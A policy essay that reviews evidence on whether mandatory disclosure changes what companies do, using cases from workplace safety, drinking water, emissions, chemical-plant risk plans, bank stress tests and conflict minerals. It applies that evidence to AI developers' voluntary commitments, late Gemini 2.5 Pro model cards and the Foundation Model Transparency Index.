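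In the working paper, Johnson (2017) estimated that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28–48%. In the published paper, Johnson estimates that it would take 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The working paper's estimate was at least 40, so the figure depends heavily on the method of calculation, but either would be a large gain for an agency that, with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1% of workplaces a year.

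These estimates are less certain because OSHA finds violations only where it inspects. A press release could prompt nervous workers at fairly safe companies to complain about small problems. Inspectors would then visit more safe workplaces and find fewer violations per visit, even if no employer had changed anything. Johnson works through this problem formally in an online appendix. Evidence on injuries makes it less worrying, because serious accidents trigger their own inspections and the draft also found fewer of these inspections near publicised workplaces.

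Employers improved only in places where unions were strong, whether or not their own workers were unionized. Johnson infers that managers feared how workers would use the information, for example to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The American Economic Association adds, in an article about the study, that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might make press releases less effective. AI researchers are rarely unionized, but they may have similar influence because they can change jobs easily.

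OSHA's press releases described specific violations that inspectors had found and the fines for them. Readers didn't have to estimate a risk or judge whether it was acceptable, because the law had already settled that.

### Warning people who can't switch

Under a 1996 law, American water suppliers must send customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. Large suppliers have to mail it directly, while smaller ones can use less conspicuous methods. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that suppliers that had to mail their reports cut their total violations by 30–44%, even though few households can change their water supplier.

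Since customers could not leave, the pressure presumably came from complaints, local politics or managers' own embarrassment. This is relevant to AI because people who could die in an AI-related disaster often have no business relationship to end either. However, many water suppliers, unlike AI companies, are public bodies whose managers answer to local voters.

The comparison between large and small suppliers is also imperfect, because large ones have more engineers and money and might have responded faster to other new rules. Suppliers also take their own water samples. If a standard allows 5% of samples to fail and 3 out of 50 do, the supplier is in violation. It could fix the pipes, or take 20 more samples from clean parts of the network and lower the failure rate to 4.3%.

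### Greenhouse gases and toxic chemicals

Two studies of greenhouse gas reporting reached almost the same figure using different methods. In 2013 Britain required its listed companies to publish their emissions in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues compared these companies with others in Europe and reported in 2021 that the rule had reduced emissions by about 8%, with no significant change in gross margins. The plant-level data they used was already public through Europe's carbon market, so this rule, too, moved known facts to a more prominent place. Britain also began charging power stations an extra carbon tax in 2013, so any estimate of the rule's effect has to separate it from the effect of the tax.

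Tomar's 2023 study of an American programme found that emissions from thousands of industrial facilities fell by 7.9% after the government published them. The evidence suggested that managers used the data to compare themselves with competitors, and that this gave those who found they were doing badly a target. Most of the measurements came from the programme itself, so there was little earlier data to show how emissions would have changed without it.

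The Toxics Release Inventory, the best-known American disclosure programme, is much harder to assess. Since the late 1980s it has required factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government puts the results in a public database. Reported releases fell by 43% in the first decade while industrial output grew, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000).

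It is hard to credit publication with the whole fall, for three reasons. No comparable national figures exist from before the inventory, so nobody can say whether releases were already falling. Congress also tightened the air pollution laws in 1990. And EPA acknowledged that some of the reported decline came from changes in how companies estimated their releases. In 2006 de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with air monitor readings and found that large reported reductions in some chemicals did not always show up in the readings.

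EPA also looked at seven companies that newspapers had repeatedly named among the country's worst polluters. These companies cut their releases by between 65% and 95% from 1990 to 1996, well above the national trend. EPA then examined nine plants that had received bad local publicity. Their releases fell, while those of similar plants without the publicity did not. EPA called this an informal assessment, and its flaw is that journalists pick companies with unusually bad numbers, which tend to improve anyway. A plant that had one large spill in 1990 would make the list and then look much better in 1991 even if it did nothing.

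### A famous result that did not hold up

For years the standard example of successful disclosure was the restaurant hygiene grade. Los Angeles County introduced A, B and C grade cards in 1998. In 2003 the economists Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, diners had become more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. The hospital data made the result especially persuasive because they didn't depend on inspectors, who might give a restaurant the extra point it needed for an A.

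Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the effect of restaurant grade cards in 2019, using more years of hospital records and separate data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the cards appeared, and that illness there fell as the outbreak ended. When they repeated the analysis for other southern counties, which had not changed their restaurant grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

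Hygiene grades may still help diners find a clean kitchen, and the new study could have missed a modest effect on illness. But the case shows how easily a disclosure policy can get credit for an unrelated change. Jin and Leslie had a comparison group, several measures and a plausible explanation, and their figure stood for 16 years.

### When surgeons avoid the sickest patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published each hospital's and each surgeon's death rates for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows things that the adjustment leaves out. Surgeons could therefore improve their figures without operating any better, by turning away patients who were at higher risk than the adjustment showed.

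Suppose a hospital sees 100 healthier patients, of whom 1% die in surgery, and 100 sicker ones. Of the sicker patients, 10% die if they have surgery and 20% if they don't. The official adjustment does not distinguish between the two groups, and the hospital starts turning away half the sicker patients.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have surgery | 200 | 150 |
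| Deaths among them | 11 | 6 |
| Published death rate | 5.5% | 4% |
| Deaths among all 200 patients | 11 | 16 |

The hospital looks safer although five more people have died.

Dranove and colleagues (2003) used the records of elderly heart patients across the United States to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states, before and after the two states published report cards on heart surgery. After publication, surgeons there shifted towards healthier patients, total spending rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. They studied only the first few years, so they could have missed later benefits, such as weak surgeons retiring or hospitals copying better ones. They also assumed that without the report cards, the two states would have followed the same path as the others.

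The surgeons responded to publication, as its supporters wanted, but they focused on the published number, and the easiest way to improve it was to change who they treated. Mines and water suppliers have fewer chances to do this because they can't easily choose safer rock or cleaner rivers.

### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people and injured more than 100,000. Congress responded over several years, and in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 it told EPA to require risk management plans from plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. It also required that the plans be available to the public. About 15,000 plants had submitted plans by 2000.

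Each plan includes the plant's accident record, safety programme and emergency arrangements. It also includes an "off-site consequence analysis", which describes how a worst-case accident and a less extreme one would affect the neighbours. For a water treatment plant that uses chlorine, the worst case might be that a full tank empties in ten minutes. The company calculates how far the gas could drift at dangerous concentrations, then counts the people, schools and hospitals within that distance.

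EPA relied partly on publicity to make this work. Many plants already had to follow similar safety rules, so their main new duty was to prepare the scenarios and a plan that the public could read. EPA expected neighbours who learned they lived inside the circle to ask questions, and companies to reduce the danger to avoid those questions.

The scenarios resemble what AI companies might publish about catastrophic risk, since they concern accidents that have mostly never happened and would hurt people outside the company. But the analysis, like several AI companies' definitions of severe harm, covers severity and not likelihood. Plants also do not have to state how much risk they accept.

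Leaving out likelihood also affects which safety measures look worthwhile. Storing less chlorine shrinks the worst-case circle, but better alarms don't, even though they make a disaster less likely. That is a good incentive where a plant can switch to a safer chemical. But the worst case is generally based on the largest single container, so a plant could also shrink the circle greatly by replacing one 90-ton rail car with ninety one-ton cylinders. Workers would then have to connect and disconnect many more containers, which might make small leaks more common.

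### Why the public could not see them

EPA had intended to put the plans online. Security officials and others worried that terrorists could search such a database for the plants whose destruction would kill the most people. In August 1999, weeks after the first plans were due, Congress temporarily exempted the scenarios from freedom-of-information requests. The government then weighed the dangers of publication against its benefits. The table shows how access has changed since.

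| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The government moves the scenarios to federal reading rooms. |
| 2017 | EPA tells plants to give other hazard information to anyone who asks, within 45 days. Most of the 2017 rule's key provisions never take effect. |
| 2019 | EPA withdraws that duty, citing security. |
| 2024 | EPA restores it for people who live, work or spend much time within six miles of a plant. It also opens an online search tool for the less sensitive parts of the plans. |
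| 2026 | EPA proposes to drop the duty again and keep the tool, without its map. |

In August 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* that it expected a final rule later that year.

The scenarios themselves stayed in the reading rooms throughout. A visitor can ask about up to ten plants a year anywhere in the country, plus any that threaten the area where the visitor lives or works. Visitors could not copy the documents, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. In 2003 EPA proposed removing worst-case details from the plans' summaries as well, according to *EPA wants to revise risk management plans* (2003), a report in the trade magazine ISHN. In its latest proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA acknowledges that even large states have few reading rooms and that these are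 generally far from the plants.

Inconvenience of this kind can defeat a disclosure rule. By 2000 about 560,000 American facilities had to report their hazardous chemicals to local emergency committees, which would show the reports to anyone who asked. The committees together received only about 3,500 requests a year, while a campaign group's website that ranked polluters and explained the health effects of their chemicals was getting about 600,000 page views a month. Very few people attended the public meetings that plants had to hold about their worst-case scenarios. Chemical companies in West Virginia had more success in 1994 when they presented their scenarios at a shopping centre on a Saturday. Some residents who saw them later formed groups and pressed the companies about using less toxic substances.

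It is unclear whether secrecy prevented any attacks. In 2000 the Department of Justice concluded that a collection of such data would help criminals choose targets. EPA said in 2026 that it knew of no new evidence linking the release of sensitive plan data to crime, and cited a database that recorded no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s. But the most frightening parts of the plans have been hard to obtain for most of the plans' existence, so the absence of attacks could mean that the restrictions worked or that they were unnecessary. AI companies face the same uncertainty when they redact details of how someone might misuse a model.

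### Did the scenarios reduce accidents?

In 2000 EPA predicted that publishing complete plans, including the scenarios, would probably lead to a "significant reduction in the number and severity" of accidents. EPA could not test the prediction because the plans were less than a year old and few people had seen the scenarios. In 2026 it was still citing the prediction to support public access, which suggests that no later study had measured the effect, since EPA would have had good reason to cite one.

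The most direct evidence is an episode in Washington, D.C. The Blue Plains wastewater plant had voluntarily described an accident scenario in the summary of its plan. In late 1999 the *Washington Post* ran a series of articles about the scenario, the health effects of the plant's chlorine and sulphur dioxide, and apparent problems with its safeguards. The mayor and the plant's operator immediately promised to fix the problems. They improved security and decided to replace the chlorine a year and a half ahead of schedule. The publicity evidently mattered, but it combined the scenario with reports of actual faults, and managers had already decided to get rid of the chlorine eventually.

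EPA found another hint in Delaware and Nevada, where plants already had to follow state accident-prevention laws. The states kept the plants' reports and showed them only on request. When the federal programme arrived, a number of these plants switched chemicals or held smaller amounts to avoid filing a plan the public could see. EPA argued that cost was an unlikely explanation because the plants had already paid for most of the safety measures. This suggests that the prospect of publication alone can change what a company does. However, EPA did not report how many plants made these changes or whether they had fewer accidents afterwards. Some may just have wanted to avoid a second regulator.

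EPA also examined accidental releases in four states during the 1990s. Fixed sites had to report a lot to the public, and their releases of hazardous substances fell by 60% from their 1992 peak. Oil spills and transport accidents, which received less public scrutiny, showed no clear trend. They are an imperfect comparison group because OSHA introduced a major safety rule for chemical processes in 1992 that covered many of the fixed sites. Measuring from the worst year also makes any decline look larger. The evidence does not cover the worst-case scenarios, which did not yet exist.

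The accident record since then doesn't settle the question either. Plants reported about 380 accidents a year between mid-1994 and mid-1999, a few of them minor. They reported 147 in 2014, about one for every 84 plants, and 81 in 2023, about one for every 142. Public access to the scenarios hardly changed between 2014 and 2023, so it can't explain the later fall. Managers may have learned something by writing the scenarios, but plants also had to follow the programme's safety rules and undergo inspections. No group of similar plants had only the scenarios or only the rules and inspections, so their effects can't be separated.

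Sources disagree about whether chemical accidents are rising or falling. Gross (2026), in *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations*, reports that chemical releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. The two counts probably cover different accidents and years.

### Observed outcomes and estimated risks

Almost every study with a clear result concerns disclosure of something that had already happened. Inspectors counted violations at mines and workplaces, laboratories tested water, and meters or fuel records showed emissions. The scenarios for chemical plants and an AI company's estimate of catastrophic risk both describe something that might happen.

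When a company publishes observed outcomes, a manager who spends money on safety can see the figures improve within a year or two, and so can anyone pressing the company to improve. Outsiders can often check the figures too. An AI company publishes outcomes of this kind when it reports how many times attackers got past its filters or a model disobeyed instructions. The research gives some reason to expect such figures to affect what companies do, though it also gives reason to expect that companies will sometimes improve the figure instead of what it measures.

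An estimate of a rare disaster gives much weaker feedback. If 12,000 chemical plants each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, there would be an average of 2.4 disasters in 20 years. If publication halved the risk, the average would fall to 1.2. The table shows how often each number of disasters would occur by chance.

| Disasters in 20 years | Probability if publication has no effect | Probability if publication halves the risk |
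|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 30% |
| One | 22% | 36% |
| Two | 26% | 22% |
| Three or more | 43% | 12% |

If two disasters occurred in 20 years, a researcher could say almost nothing about whether publication had worked. Even 20 years without a disaster would be only modest evidence that it had. Chemical plants outnumber frontier AI developers by about a thousand to one, and no one would want to measure the effect of publication by waiting for enough AI catastrophes.

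Researchers can look for effects on more frequent events instead, such as small leaks or failed safeguards, but these are useful only if they have the same causes as the disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. A fall in slips and cut hands was little evidence that a tower full of petrol components would not overflow. Publishing only the refineries' injury rates would probably have reassured the public too.

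An inspector can check how much chlorine a chemical plant stores, and a company that removes the chlorine has reduced the danger from it. Outsiders can also observe whether an AI developer delays a model or restricts who uses it, but they have no equally direct way to tell how much harm the model could do. A lower published estimate of that harm might therefore mean that the company had made the model safer, or only that it had changed its mind about the risk.

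## Did financial risk disclosure change what firms do?

Companies have been legally required to publish financial information for most of a century, and researchers have studied the effects on investors in detail. They know much less about whether disclosure makes firms take less risk. American banks lent more cautiously after regulators began publishing stress tests, but the tests also affected how much capital each bank needed, which probably mattered more than publication.

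### Effects on investors and effects on the firm

Suppose a mining company discloses that one of its dams is weak, and its shares fall by 5%. Shareholders who sold in time have protected themselves, but the people living below the dam are no safer until the company repairs it. *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2015), a review of the research, uses the term "real effect" for any change in what a firm does in the real economy, such as how it invests, because of a disclosure rule. The repair would be a real effect. The lower share price might push the company to make it, but a study that measures only the price cannot show whether it did.

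Leuz and Wysocki found few studies of whether disclosure rules change what firms do, and few studies of any effect that could establish causation. Causation is hard to establish partly because governments often write disclosure rules after a scandal, when firms already have other reasons to change. The accounting fraud at Enron came to light in 2001, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next year. Companies were probably trying to reassure investors anyway, so simply comparing their conduct before and after the act would overstate its effect. Most rules also start on one date for nearly every listed firm, which leaves few similar firms to compare them with. And some firms avoid the rules. Leuz and Wysocki cite evidence that some companies cut investment to stay small enough for Sarbanes-Oxley's exemptions. Repeating such studies doesn't help much if they all share the same weakness.

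Granja (2014), a historical study of American banks, has a better design. Between the 1860s and the 1910s, states introduced disclosure rules at different times for the banks they regulated, while federally regulated banks in the same states remained under separate rules. Using the federal banks as a comparison group, Granja found that state banks failed less often after the rules were introduced, even though they held less capital. Depositors had no federal insurance then, so they had good reason to pay attention to a bank's accounts, and they could move their money elsewhere.

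Campaigners can also put pressure on companies. British companies had to list all their subsidiaries, but many did not until an activist group pressed them. The group then named companies with subsidiaries in tax havens. Dyreng and colleagues (2015) found that the companies the group targeted later reported higher effective tax rates.

### Warnings in annual reports

Since 2005 the SEC has made most American listed companies include a section on risk factors in their annual reports. Companies originally had to disclose "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". In 2020 the SEC changed the standard to "material" factors and required a short summary if the section ran to more than 15 pages. The smallest companies are exempt. Chiu (2017) points out that the rest have discretion over the content because the SEC gives only broad guidance. A company can warn that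 a cyberattack might harm its business without saying whether the chance is 1% or 50%, or how high a chance it would accept.

Companies do have to take the risk section seriously. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reports that false or incomplete statements can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges, and that Fortune 500 companies devote an average of 13 pages to risk.

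The warnings do contain some information. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, found that riskier firms listed more risk factors and gave more space to the types of risk they actually faced. Investors also seemed to use the information to value the shares. In 2016 Hope, Hu and Lu measured how specific the warnings were by counting details such as names, places, dates and amounts of money. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific warnings, and analysts could better judge the company's risk. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors between annual reports had lower share returns around the date of the update.

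But the reports have also become longer and more repetitive. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence found in 2017 that the typical annual report roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, to nearly 50,000 words. It also became less specific and harder to read, and used more standard phrases. Risk factors were one of three topics that together accounted for most of the growth. Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape* describes a separate analysis of 50 large companies, which called their warnings vague, repetitive and "boilerplate".

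These findings are compatible, since a long section of mostly standard text can still contain a few informative sentences. The favourable evidence may be out of date, however. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang note in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* that most of the academic evidence predates the financial crisis, and that regulators think less of the warnings than academics do.

US law gives companies a reason to list many risks. Companies have some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong if they published "meaningful cautionary language", and Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, observe that risk factors may qualify. Because omitting a risk could lead to a lawsuit and adding one takes only a paragraph, a lawyer would include even risks that nobody at the company is worried about.

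All of this research measures either the text of the disclosures or investors' response to it. It does not show whether, for example, a company that warned of factory fires later had fewer of them.

### Warnings about AI

Warning about AI is now almost routine for listed companies. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* describes a review of 503 annual reports filed in 2025, 380 of which added or expanded a warning about AI. It also reports a Maastricht University finding that 43% of all companies filing in 2024 mentioned AI among their risks, about seven times the share in 2022.

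Many of these companies started using AI more, but the danger it posed to them probably did not grow sixfold in two years. Their lawyers also read other companies' disclosures. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2025), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, describe the drafting of risk factors as "inherently defensive" and often influenced by what peers disclose, so the most common warnings may not reflect what a company worries about most. The SEC has no specific rule on AI disclosure, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), so companies look to each other for a standard.

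The main concerns in the Conference Board's report are damage to reputation, security and compliance. Like the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, these are mostly about losses to the company. The surveys count mentions of risks, so they cannot show whether disclosure led any company to delay an AI product or add a safeguard.

### How a bank stress test works

In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The Federal Reserve publishes each bank's results by name. The table shows two invented banks with equal capital. The risky one has lent more to property developers and credit-card customers.

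| | Cautious bank | Risky bank |
|---|---|---|
| Capital before the recession, as a share of assets | 10% | 10% |
| Losses in the imagined recession | 3% | 6% |
| Capital left | 7% | 4% |
| Basic minimum | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Capital it must hold now (minimum plus estimated losses) | 7.5% | 10.5% |

The last row shows a simplified version of the rule the Federal Reserve introduced in 2020, with assets adjusted for risk. The risky bank is half a percentage point short, so it faces limits on dividends and share buybacks until it raises capital or makes safer loans. Its managers would have to respond even if only the regulator saw the result.

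Earlier tests had consequences too. The first, in 2009, found that ten of the 19 largest American banks together needed about $75 billion more capital, and the government was ready to supply it if investors would not. In later years the Federal Reserve could reject a bank's plans for paying its shareholders. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan because it doubted the bank's methods for projecting losses, even though the bank's estimated capital had stayed above the minimum. The decision stopped Citigroup from raising its dividend and buying back more than $6 billion of shares.

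### What the tests did to lending

The tested banks became more careful. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests*, found that they reduced their lending, particularly to relatively risky borrowers. According to the summary of these findings in Zeng and Shapiro's *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, the banks also charged more for loans and cut back on commercial property and credit card lending. Acharya and colleagues' results did not support the opposite hypothesis, that banks would lend more to risky customers because they pay higher interest.

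*Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests moved small-business credit from riskier places to safer ones. They mainly raised interest rates where they had branches and knew the local businesses, and were more likely to pull out where they had no branches. Total lending to small firms did not fall, because smaller banks that did not face the tests seem to have filled the gap.

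Some of the risk therefore moved to other lenders. That may still have made the financial system safer, since a small bank's failure does less damage than a large one's. But if AI disclosure rules made the largest developers turn away dangerous customers, and those customers went to a small developer with an equally capable model, the chance of a disaster could stay the same or rise.

### Was it publication or the capital requirement?

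Cortés and colleagues think banks were responding to the extra capital they had to hold. The Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?* explains that the tests directly link the riskiness of a bank's loans to the capital it must hold. In the example above, a loan that would lose 6% of its value in a recession needs more of the shareholders' money behind it than one that would lose 3%. A bank would therefore charge more for the riskier loan even if it did not care about its reputation.

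American banks faced the capital requirement, closer scrutiny from supervisors and publication of their results at the same time, so the change in their lending cannot show the effect of publication alone. A 2022 European Central Bank test comes closer to separating these effects. It examined how banks would cope with climate change and policies to limit it. The test did not affect capital requirements, and the central bank did not publish individual banks' results. Even so, *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests* found that banks that took part cut their lending to industries with high greenhouse gas emissions, compared with banks that did not.

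Carrying out the analysis for a supervisor was apparently enough to change what some banks did, but only those that performed best in the test made significant cuts. The others, which had more to fix, did not clearly respond. If AI companies behaved similarly, a confidential assessment with no consequences would mainly help the companies that were already careful.

### The costs of publishing a test

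Publishing stress test results can also do harm. In an appendix to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Capital Study Report* (2014), the economists Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra weigh the benefits of disclosure, such as market discipline, against several costs.

Publishing test results can prevent banks from insuring each other. Suppose that one of ten banks is going to lose $10 billion, but nobody knows which. Each would agree to cover $1 billion of the loss, and all ten would survive. If a published test reveals the weak bank before they sign the agreement, the other nine have no reason to sign. Depositors and lenders might also withdraw their money from a bank that did badly, causing it to fail when it would otherwise have recovered.

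Disclosure may also lead managers to prepare for the test in ways that harm the bank's long-term health. If the regulator's scenario always includes a collapse in house prices, a bank can sell its mortgages and buy equally risky assets that the scenario does not cover. Goldstein and Sapra add that traders may do less of their own research once an official result is available, which leaves regulators with less to learn from market prices.

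AI developers do not insure one another in this way, and their customers have no deposits to withdraw in a panic. But the incentive to prepare for a known test applies fully to AI developers. Independent research may also decline if outsiders rely on a company's published rating and stop looking for dangers themselves.

### Do banks that publish their risk appetite take less risk?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether financial risk disclosure changed what firms do. This is a serious gap, because it is the financial question closest to whether publishing risk assessments changes what AI companies do.

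A simple comparison would be misleading, because a cautious bank has more reason to publish its limit than a reckless one.

A rule that covers every bank removes that problem, but its effect can be hard to separate from the effects of other rules introduced with it. Since 2014, European Union law has required banks to publish a short statement, approved by their directors, on how the bank's overall risk compares with the tolerance the directors have set. The same legislation also tightened capital requirements, so if European banks took less risk afterwards, either change could be the reason.

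Ellul and Yerramilli did not look at what the banks published, so their research does not show whether disclosure changes what firms do. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both exceeded their internal risk limits, so having a limit does not ensure that a bank stays within it. Publishing the limits might have made the breaches more embarrassing, or it might have led both banks to set looser limits from the start.

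### Conflict minerals: reporting without knowing

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo make money from tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold, which manufacturers use in electronics and many other products. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also required the mine-safety reports, required companies to disclose whether they used these minerals from Congo or its neighbours. Congress hoped that publicity would reduce the armed groups' income. The SEC adopted a rule in 2012, and companies began filing in 2014.

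A company first makes a "reasonable" inquiry into where its minerals came from, usually by sending questionnaires to its suppliers. If it has reason to think they came from the region and not from scrap, it must investigate further and publish a report. The source can be hard to trace because a phone maker may buy a component from a firm that bought metal from a trader, who bought it from a smelter that mixed ore from dozens of mines. Smugglers also attach false papers to ore from mines that armed groups control.

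*Conflict Minerals* (2024) is the final review of the rule by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The table compares its estimates for 2023 with those for 2015, most of which come from GAO (2016).

| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that filed | 1,283 | 1,017 |
| Share that carried out the fuller investigation | 79% | 94% |
| Of those, share that could not determine the source | 67% | 62% |
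| Of those, share that could say whether armed groups benefited | About 3% | 15% |

The apparent improvement from 67% to 62% is within the margin of error, because GAO bases its estimates on a sample of 100 filings. In 2023, close to 600 companies still did not know where their minerals came from after investigating and reporting to the SEC.

Every company in the 2023 sample that could say whether its minerals had benefited armed groups said that they had not. Perhaps careful companies are better at both tracing their minerals and avoiding bad suppliers. But a company that found troubling signs could also have stopped investigating and reported that it could not tell, which is a safe answer under the rule. An AI company that had to state its residual risk could likewise stop investigating and report that it did not know.

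The duty to report on conflict minerals changed some of what companies do. Experts and industry representatives told GAO that it had encouraged companies to trace their minerals and had raised awareness of the problem. Companies kept investigating even after SEC staff said in April 2017 that they would not recommend action against those that skipped the fuller investigation and report. That position still stands, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*. Companies may have continued because of pressure from customers and investors, or simply because they had already paid for a system to do it.

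GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. The rule was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines, perhaps because armed groups had more reason to fight over gold, which is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals. The SEC disputed some of these findings, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change them.

In June 2026 the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the conflict minerals reporting requirement. They cited an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply. They also argued that many firms had distanced themselves from the Congo region, and quoted an official who told Congress that the result was an "Africa-free" minerals market instead of a "conflict-free" one. Their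 letter is advocacy, and they also want American companies to compete with China for these minerals. But firms have an obvious reason to leave, because a manufacturer that stops buying from Congo can file a much simpler report. Honest miners there then lose a customer, and the armed groups sell to someone who does not have to file.

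## Has publication changed what AI companies do?

Publication has changed what AI companies disclose and may have changed some of what they do. But almost every precaution that looks like a response to publication has another plausible cause, such as an accident, a new law or a problem the company found by itself.

### Do companies publish what they promised?

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, to report publicly on what the models can do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the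 end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple scored lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cutoff. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The scores measure how much public evidence of compliance exists, rather than compliance itself. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. The companies had promised to secure their model weights but not to describe how, so a firm with excellent but secret security would score zero on that commitment.

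The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. A company that had for years paid outsiders to find security flaws could score the same as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each promise six months after making it, partly so that others can tell these two cases apart.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

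Google had promised the White House, and then the governments at the Seoul summit, to report publicly on its models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, without a model card (Google's name for a system card). TIME magazine later reconstructed most of what happened next.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model. |
| 3 April | A Google manager calls the release "experimental" and says a model card will come with the full launch. |
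| 9 April | Fortune reports that the missing card appears to break Google's promises. |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card with a brief section on safety. |
| 28 April | Google replaces it with a 17-page version that describes specific tests. |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report. |
| 29 August | Sixty British parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its promise. |

Criticism probably led Google to publish both documents sooner. The first card appeared a week after the Fortune article and before the full launch, earlier than Google's manager had said to expect it. The fuller version came twelve days later, after a policy expert had called the first one "meager", as Fortune reported. But Google's staff may already have been working on both documents.

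The criticism did not affect the release itself. Google had offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users within days of launching it, well before it published the first card. Google also told TIME that it gave the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after the release.

Google may not have broken its word as clearly as the letter suggests, because the Seoul promise to "publicly report" had no deadline. Google said it was fulfilling its commitments. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the parliamentarians asked Google to close the loophole by setting a fixed timetable, defining deployment as the moment the public gets access, and naming outside testers.

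Other companies used the same freedom. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after release, and published none for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider that a frontier model. By late August xAI had published nothing on the safety of Grok 4, which it had released in July. These companies would presumably have been late less often if they had lost many customers or contracts over it. California has since required a report on each new frontier model, so better punctuality from 2026 onwards would be stronger evidence of the law's effect than of the effect of companies' promises.

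### Scores for transparency

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition and the two before it.

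| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies wrote for the index | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies' reports for seven, researchers' own searches for six | 41 |

The rise and the fall are both partly due to the researchers' methods. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed information for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 they changed many of the indicators and raised the standard for others. Suppose a company discloses the same facts in both years and meets 58 indicators in the first. If the researchers replace 40 indicators, 25 of which it had met, and it meets only 8 of the new ones, its score falls to 41.

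Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. A harder test also doesn't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37 while Amazon lost only 2. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

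The index seems to have had its largest effect in 2024, when some companies set up internal processes to answer its questions. This change in conduct was modest because it involved only filling in a report. The effect faded quickly once companies could decline to answer without much embarrassment.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues think large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The index doesn't measure danger, and a company could describe its training data perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

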